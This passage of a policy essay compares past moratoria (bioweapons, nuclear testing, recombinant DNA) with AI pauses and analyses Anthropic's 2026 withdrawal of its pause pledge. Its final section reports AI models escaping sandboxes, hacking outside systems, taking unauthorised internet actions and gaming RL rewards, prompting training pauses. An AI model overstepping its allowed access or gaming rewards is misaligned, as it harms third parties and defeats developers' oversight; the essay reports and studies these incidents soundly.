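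Ovchinnikov's main military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Smirnov had to answer officers who thought that a nuclear power did not need biological weapons, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. Smirnov probably replied that the Americans had lied and had only moved the work to companies and universities. Much of this is inference, because the relevant Soviet documents are still secret and the scientists who later gave interviews did not take part in the top-level decisions.

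There is better evidence that many people in the Soviet programme did not believe the United States had given up biological weapons. The Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same.

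The American government had encouraged this belief by running a covert campaign in the late 1960s to make the Soviet Union think that it had a secret biological weapons programme. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", as the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they conclude that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought that the Americans were doing so. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader's promise to be careful makes the laggard safer only if the laggard believes it. Nixon's promise was true, but the American government had given the Soviet Union reasons to doubt it.

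The United States lost very little by giving up biological weapons alone. Its own germ weapons would not have protected Americans from Soviet ones. Vaccines and better diagnosis might have, and Nixon kept the research on those. Nuclear weapons could still deter an attack. The clearest loss came from declassifying information about the old programme, since one Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design. The treaty may also have done harm by making it look as though the Soviet Union had stopped too. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on the Soviet programme during the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value".

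The effect on the total risk was disappointing, because the Soviet biological weapons programme grew into the largest in history after the American one had closed. In 1979 anthrax from a Soviet military plant caused an epidemic in the city of Sverdlovsk. But if the United States had carried on, two large programmes could have had accidents, and Smirnov's claim about the Americans would have been true. The result most resembles the case in which one developer stops and the others carry on much as before.

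The convention's members have still not agreed on how to check compliance. A working group on strengthening the treaty met for the ninth time in August 2026 (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). Russia is one obstacle, but the United States has been another. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it gave lukewarm answers for decades to countries that wanted legally binding verification, until President Donald Trump proposed a change of course in 2025.

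### The nuclear test moratorium

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and people around the world grew afraid of the radioactive fallout. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified American documents to describe what followed. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests unilaterally. State Department analysts thought the Soviet leaders probably saw a ban as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb without giving up much themselves.

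The United States and Britain kept testing, but the Soviet announcement put them under strong political pressure. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". President Dwight Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could detect a violation. That summer, experts meeting in Geneva concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

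The day after the experts finished their report, Eisenhower committed the United States to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did the same. All three then hurried through more tests in September and October. The unilateral Soviet halt therefore lasted about half a year and ended before the joint one began in November. It still helped bring about the joint halt by making it politically harder for the West to keep testing.

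A halt to nuclear testing was less of a sacrifice for the United States than it looked, because the country was ahead. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised that by the end of 1958 it should lead in nearly every weight class of weapon, so a ban would preserve its advantage. But military leaders insisted that only continued testing could keep the country ahead. Britain was further behind and wanted something in return, and Eisenhower secured its participation by agreeing to share American weapon designs. This resembles the bargain that Stafford and Trager model, in which a leader shares some of its discoveries with a laggard that holds back.

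The three governments never built the 170 posts, because they could not agree on who would staff them or when inspectors could visit a suspicious site. Small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. In early 1959 the Americans announced new data suggesting that telling them apart was harder than the Geneva experts had thought, and the Soviet delegates suspected a diversion. The data were wrong because a US Air Force office had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The office's work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

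The United States then wanted 20 inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 the Americans officially wanted eight to ten, and President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not go above three. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviet Union had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver. Inspections would have exposed this useful bluff even if the Soviet Union never cheated.

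American officials also disagreed about how good verification had to be. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, would have accepted an imperfect system if the chance of getting caught was high enough to deter cheating. Conservative senators wanted an ironclad system and judged a ban by that standard. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, later argued that the risk to the United States was greater without a treaty than with one. Like Herter, he was comparing an imperfect ban with an unrestricted arms race.

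By 1961 the question of resuming nuclear tests dominated Kennedy's discussions of arms control, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Khrushchev's generals were also pressing him to resume, and he did so first, on 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin. Two months later the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons. Kennedy had resumed underground tests within about two weeks of the 1 September test, but he waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere.

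The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Averaged over 1959–1962, that is more than 50 a year, compared with fewer than 40 atmospheric tests a year in 1953–1958. The later count includes underground tests, so the two are not fully comparable, but they suggest that the moratorium mostly postponed explosions. The Soviet Union's return to testing did not decide the arms race, however. The United States noticed immediately and could respond in kind, as the threat of retaliation requires in the repeated games of the previous section.

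In 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground nuclear tests because they could not agree on how to verify a ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could monitor the other without sending inspectors. Both sides could still test underground, at greater expense. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after the Joint Chiefs of Staff had won promises about further testing and better monitoring.

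The three governments stopped testing in the atmosphere, and more than a hundred countries signed the treaty. France and China did not sign it. China held 23 atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980, and France held 50 in the South Pacific. Burr and Montford consider the treaty a success for public health but a failure as arms control, because underground testing became routine and both superpowers kept improving their weapons. By 2003 scientists could detect almost any test above one kiloton, but the United States and China had still not ratified the complete test ban they signed in 1996.

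### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had joined genes from a bacterium to the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in animals. Colleagues worried about what would happen if bacteria carrying such a virus escaped, so Berg postponed putting the combined DNA into bacteria.

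In April 1974 Berg met seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote an open letter, published in *Science* on 26 July, asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the dangers. Time's *Doomsday* lists these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

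Nobody inspected laboratories. The field was small, and much of it was in the United States and relied on public money. University biologists also had little reason to break the moratorium, because they get credit for an experiment by publishing it, and publication would have revealed the breach. Complying meant a delay of seven months, but nearly all competitors shared it, so few people had to fear losing a discovery to a less scrupulous laboratory. Commercial work did not stop. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of the inventors co-founded Genentech in 1976.

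About 150 scientists, along with lawyers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its likely danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed room with airlocks. For riskier experiments they also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few kinds of experiment remained forbidden. The rules applied only to NIH-funded researchers, and the agency began to relax them within three years as no evidence of harm appeared.

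The moratorium can be called "universally observed" only for research that outsiders could see. A secret Soviet order of 1971 had made military use of modern biotechnology a high priority, and the programme went on to engineer germs for weapons and do experiments of the kind that worried Berg. It is unknown whether any Soviet weapons laboratory did such work during those seven months, but Berg's group had no way to check. The moratorium constrained only people who wanted to publish their results.

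### How far the cases carry over to AI

The same four variables help to explain the outcomes of all three cases.

| | Biological weapons | Nuclear tests | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of what people gave up | Low for a nuclear power | High, but a halt favoured the leader | High, but only for months |
| Chance of detecting a breach | Poor | Good in the atmosphere, poor underground | Good for published work |
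| Who had to agree | Any state with laboratories | Three states, with France and China outside | A small research community |
| Safer way to continue | Defensive research | Underground testing | Graded containment |

These moratoria are all cases in which somebody stopped, so they make restraint look more common than it is. RAND, an American research organisation, also compares AI with the internet and encryption, which spread without a similar halt.

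The comparison with earlier moratoria is least encouraging on the value of what a developer would give up. The only unilateral halt that lasted for decades was Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, which the United States thought nearly useless. Advanced AI, by contrast, is the main product of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and governments want it for their armed forces. A developer would lose little revenue by refusing to let its models help design a pathogen, since few customers want that. Javorsky argues in *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One* that the American approach to bioweapons and biotechnology suits AI better than the nuclear comparison does. That may be true of rules for dangerous uses, but Nixon's decision doesn't show that anyone would unilaterally give up a profitable general technology.

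*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to rely on norms, voluntary transparency and communities of experts where formal verification is too hard. The Biological Weapons Convention had a strong norm and, later, regular exchanges of information, but the Soviet Union still ran a secret bioweapons programme. A joint AI pause that relied on these measures alone would be open to the same kind of cheating.

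The Käte Hamburger Kolleg's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that governments had to negotiate the lines between safe and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, and adopted the instruments they could agree on, even if these were not the most foolproof. It makes this argument in response to the common objection that such lines are clear for nuclear technology but don't exist for AI. The 1963 treaty, for example, banned tests above ground but not underground, because both sides could monitor tests above ground and would accept a ban there, even though a bomb tested underground is just as deadly in war. AI developers could likewise agree on a line that is easy to check, such as the size of a training run, but they might then make their models more dangerous in ways the line doesn't cover.

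Only a few companies, in two countries, train the most capable AI models, so the number of parties is less of an obstacle to a pause than people often suggest, even though AI research is far larger and more international than molecular biology was in 1974. In that respect a pause would be more like the test ban than like Asilomar. The leaders' head start is much shorter in AI, though. China tested its first bomb six years after the joint moratorium began, while the best open-weight AI models are only months behind the leading ones.

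International agreements can take years to negotiate. The Geneva test-ban talks went through 353 meetings before the Soviet delegation walked out in January 1962, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, and the treaty came more than five years after the first Soviet halt to testing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes the criticism that AI develops faster than institutions can respond.

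Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* presents the biologists' moratorium as a lesson for AI. The moratorium's most useful feature was that everyone knew a conference would follow within months and most work would probably resume. An open letter in 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, but the leading ones continued their work. They had much more money at stake than the biologists did, and there was no agreed set of precautions that would let them resume after a pause.

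AI developers have a rough equivalent of graded containment, since they can confine a model more tightly as it becomes more capable. But biologists could weaken their bacteria, and they could relax the rules after years of harmless experiments. Weakening a model removes much of what makes it worth building, and a model that behaves well at one level of capability may not do so at the next. A capable agent also has goals, unlike the bacteria, and might try to escape.

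## Anthropic's pledge to pause alone, and its withdrawal in 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy's "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. It made this promise without any agreement with its rivals, and withdrew it on 24 February 2026.

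### How the pledge worked

Until 2026 the policy paired capability thresholds with safeguards. Each threshold was a dangerous capability, such as being able to give significant help to people with basic scientific training who want to make a biological weapon. The safeguards for that threshold, known as ASL-3, included filters that block dangerous answers, controls on who could use the model without those filters, and security against theft. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before a model reached the next threshold.

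Anthropic had to test its models early enough to leave time for this. Under the 2023 version, it ran tests whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It set the warning line a factor of six below the level it considered dangerous, so a model just under the line at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. It explained in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

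Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) begins by calling the 2023 policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The 2025 version has the same wording.

Yet every version had an exception for rivals' behaviour. In 2023 the exception was very narrow and let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help to prevent it. The 2024 version widened it considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund, who quote both clauses, point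 out that the exception was in a footnote and made all the commitments conditional in principle.

### What version 3.0 removed and kept

Version 3.0 drops both the promise to pause whenever safeguards fall short and the series of increasingly strict safety levels. Anthropic had promised to meet ASL-4 standards at higher capabilities but never clearly defined those standards. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic writes of its recommendations to the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

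| What the AI could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
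| Sabotage work that people rely on it to do | Report on its abilities, its behaviour and the company's monitoring | Make a strong argument that it will not |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test the models' goals and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that users, employees and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

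The difference is largest in security. For its more dangerous thresholds, Anthropic now recommends roughly Security Level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, which should stop state hackers from stealing a model. Its old policy presented this as a standard Anthropic would meet by itself. Anthropic also dropped its promise to make an "affirmative case", a demonstration that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

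As Williams and Freund stress, Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The Roadmap lists goals on which the company will publicly grade itself, though it says these are not hard commitments. A Risk Report is due every three to six months and must estimate the total risk from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If that explanation depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission.

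### The commitments in Appendix A

Anthropic kept a conditional promise to delay. Appendix A of version 3.0 sets out three situations, two of which can require a delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which at first meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then requires a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, but only until it believes that it no longer has a significant lead.
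- **Competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then at least match their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it does.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result. It does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

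Anthropic's commitment for when it is in the lead resembles Fudenberg and Koh's example of a leader that paces alone until its rival catches up. But Anthropic has promised nothing about the situation people worry about most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless.

Anthropic also hasn't promised to delay when it can't tell how careful its competitors are. This is easy to miss because both the old policy and the new one depend on what competitors do. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and may strengthen them. The table compares the two policies for a highly capable model whose safeguards are not good enough.

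| What Anthropic knows | 2024 and 2025 versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All close competitors are careful | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close competitor is careless | May lower its safeguards | No promise to delay |
| It can't tell | Pause | No promise to delay |

Anthropic used to have a reason to keep the pledge when it did not know what safeguards its competitors had, but now it is released from the pledge in that case. This lack of knowledge is common, and the appendix warns that in many cases the company will not have enough information to know whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

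### Revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 of 8 July as the latest. That version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the same three situations as in February. In April, the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. It called this a clarification, and the sentence does not oblige it to do anything. Another revision lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

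The definition of "highly capable" has changed more. A model now qualifies if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for AI progress to be twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, and also twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI helped much, with automation a plausible cause of much of the increase. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

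In July, Anthropic added that AI does not cross the threshold if it merely keeps progress steady when progress would otherwise have slowed. The company wants to identify the start of rapid self-improvement and admits this "has proven difficult to operationalize."

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, as Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, which had access to unpublished data, finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the line by 15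 July. By METR's calculation, Zinner adds, the company's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

Under the old policy, a finding like this would have raised the question of whether to pause. Version 3.4 calls for security research, logging, tests and reports. Anthropic would have to delay only if it were clearly ahead or all its close competitors were demonstrably careful. It is hard to argue from public evidence that either condition is met, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is narrow.

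### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

Anthropic's main argument is that the combined risk from all developers matters. It writes that if one developer pauses while the others continue without strong protection, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the invented example of three developers, a lone pause raised the total risk only if the others became much more reckless. Anthropic's argument therefore requires either much more reckless competitors or a large benefit from having a careful company at the front, and the policy gives no estimate of either.

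Anthropic also complained that the pledge affected its own judgement. Crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. That incentive may lead a company to mislead the public, and perhaps itself, about the danger. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also raises a practical difficulty, arguing that no one can currently reach the highest level of security on RAND's scale.

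Defenders of the change also doubt that a lone pause would work as an alarm. They expect that, in the present political climate, it would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. They think a company that is winning is better placed to propose a joint halt than one that has dropped out. (Anthropic came close to proposing one in June 2026.) Some accept that pausing alone could be right in future, but they don't think anyone can specify the right conditions in advance.

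### Whether people had been promised more

Critics were angrier about what Anthropic's staff had told them about the old policy than about the new one. One recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. When this critic complained that Anthropic was pushing AI capabilities forward despite having seemed to promise not to, the employees replied that any such promise had been vague, but that the scaling policy was explicit and outsiders should hold the company to it. Others say that people relied on the pledge when choosing careers.

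Defenders answer that such policies were mainly meant to push companies to prepare safeguards and to give governments something tested that they could turn into law, not to bring about a voluntary pause. Early proposals openly discussed exceptions for reckless rivals, and anyone could expect the first version of a new kind of rule to change a great deal. One defender has asked for specifics about who promised what to whom, and says few have come forward.

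The critics have the stronger case about the public's impression. A reader who saw "public commitment" on the first page and an exception in a footnote would reasonably believe the first page. Williams and Freund, who are sympathetic to the change, also think Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression. By contrast, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced version 3.0.

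Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change and ended with a more positive one. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to play down how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last option because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

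They still see several losses from the withdrawal. A company that breaks a promise not to release a model without adequate safeguards would attract public anger and perhaps regulators, much more so than one that publishes a report admitting the risk and then goes ahead. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and some may now weaken theirs without publishing more in return. Anthropic could also have bound itself in less demanding ways, such as by promising a minimum level of staffing for safety work or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain capability.

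Another objection is to the idea that careful companies must keep up with careless ones. A company can stop being careful, and if Anthropic matches the speed and safeguards of its least careful rival, the world loses the benefit of having a careful company in front. Anthropic can reply that it still keeps its ASL-3 protections and publishes more than its rivals do, which is a real difference but a smaller one than the old pledge described.

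### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised

The other two leading American developers had also made their safeguards depend on rivals before Anthropic's withdrawal. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to reduce its requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's policy is closer to Anthropic's 2024 exception than to version 3.0, because strong safeguards remain the default. The last condition sets a minimum level of protection, but that level depends on the least careful developer's safeguards.

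Google DeepMind was more open about its reservations. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopted them. The company warned that its own adoption might depend on what the others did. When Anthropic separated its own plans from its advice to the industry, there was already a year-old precedent.

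OpenAI made a very different promise in its 2018 charter. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

In theory this is the most useful kind of unilateral promise, because it commits the laggard to restraint, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. The charter would also add the laggard's staff and computers to the leader's effort. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and cares enough about safety, and how close that rival is to AGI. At the end of 2026, OpenAI is still competing hard for first place with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded partly out of concern about safety. A company that believes it can win and trusts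 itself more than its rivals will seldom decide that the conditions have been met.

### Why the pledge did not last

Anthropic withdrew the pledge because it feared having to pause while careless rivals moved ahead, though it wrote in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen". The 2024 exception already covered that situation, so Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used the exception if needed. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how much a pause would hurt a leading developer, but better evidence that such a developer will not stay committed to pausing alone.

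Vague wording did a good deal of harm, because nobody could prepare for ASL-4 standards that Anthropic had not defined, or check whether the company was on course to meet them. The thresholds were also hard to apply. When Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections, in May 2025, it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its new model was low, but it had not shown that the model was dangerous. Nine months later the evidence was still inconclusive. The dispute over whether progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 or 2 suggests that more exact definitions would solve only part of the problem.

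The pledge's main weakness was that Anthropic could revise it, which would have been true even if it had been precise. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Its reasoning was plausible. If the fear is that many people will get help with weapons, they are more likely to get it by tricking a model's filters than through theft by an employee. But Anthropic was able to weaken the requirement shortly before it had to meet it, so the pledge did not bind the company.

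This also made the pledge less credible to rivals, since OpenAI's managers, like anyone else, could read the amendment rules. To be believed, Anthropic would have had to let another body, such as a regulator or a trust, veto changes. Such an arrangement could still be unilateral, but it would have made the disadvantages of acting alone much harder to escape, which is presumably why no leading developer has tried it.

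Anthropic still showed unilateral restraint after withdrawing the pledge, though it had not promised to. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), and disclosed a delay in training, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants to slow it down. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise has no threshold, test or deadline, so it is vaguer than the 2023 pledge. He also proposes legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself, which partly meets Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic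 should push harder for regulation. The company plans a policy framework on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Amodei's essay makes one precise new unilateral commitment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. If, as he supposes for the sake of argument, six more generations of models separated the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Anthropic can keep this promise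 whatever its rivals do, and an evaluator working inside the company could check it.

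## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Six months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped some of their training because their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Most of the training they stopped was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. The model often runs code and uses tools during RL, so a flaw in the set-up can let it reach real systems.

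### OpenAI's first pause

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, during a cybersecurity test. They had then compromised some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

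OpenAI also halted RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned RL run for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued under stricter controls.

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down on 7 August, when it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI's own written policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Much of the work on Astra therefore stayed on hold until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its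 hacking abilities.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). This was four to six weeks after the company disclosed the incident. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

OpenAI writes that the stricter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't say how much money or time it lost. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had been delayed by "a certain number of weeks", partly by the pause and partly by extra safety work. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

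### Anthropic's pause, and whether it followed OpenAI's

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside tester had mistakenly left an internet connection open. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

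Anthropic said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI announced a pause four days later. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had been pausing too.

Anthropic had stopped external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and had briefly stopped its own tests too. It had also paused reinforcement learning (RL) on those models for several weeks, but only in its higher-risk environments. An RL environment is a set of tasks together with the simulated computers and the scoring. By 31 August, most of the RL had resumed under new monitoring, and the remaining environments were waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic did not give a figure for the cost or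 name any release that was delayed.

Anthropic's pause probably overlapped with the 14 August statement that no pause was required. If "several weeks" means at least three, Anthropic must have stopped the training by about 10 August. Both claims can be true, since a company can pause some environments without pausing a model. But readers of the statement would not have guessed that part of the company's training was on hold.

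Anthropic was probably not copying OpenAI, because OpenAI announced its halt in RL only on 18 August. The news about Astra on 7 August could still have influenced Anthropic. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited an open letter on pacing, which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed. That explanation doesn't fit OpenAI well, because the company began pausing right after the Hugging Face incident, and the letter was a response to the wave of incidents.

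Anthropic had also slowed its training twice before OpenAI's first pause. In February it discarded three days of RL on its model Mythos Preview, which was learning to get rewards without doing the tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. In the same period, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

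The most likely explanation is that Anthropic paused because of its own incidents, which it had found because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI therefore seems to have influenced Anthropic more by disclosing that incident than by pausing.

### OpenAI's second pause and Anthropic's delay

On 20 September an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot from a training run that should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. The pause did not cover less capable models.

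OpenAI said it would resume training once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further by attacking it. Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The full halt may have lasted only about six days. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, writes that OpenAI decided on it within hours of a disclosure on 25 September about agents that had exceeded their instructions on government websites.

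The second pause can't have delayed a product by much, if it delayed one at all, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The company expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge. During the halt, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Under such a rule, developers would have to justify continuing a run, rather than continuing until they had a reason to stop, as OpenAI did in July and September.

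Anthropic's latest delay, which is of a different kind, postpones pre-training of its next model until at least January 2027. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the delay to safety and security concerns. This could become the most informative of the four cases because Anthropic had the top-ranked model when it announced the delay.

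### Whether either company lost ground

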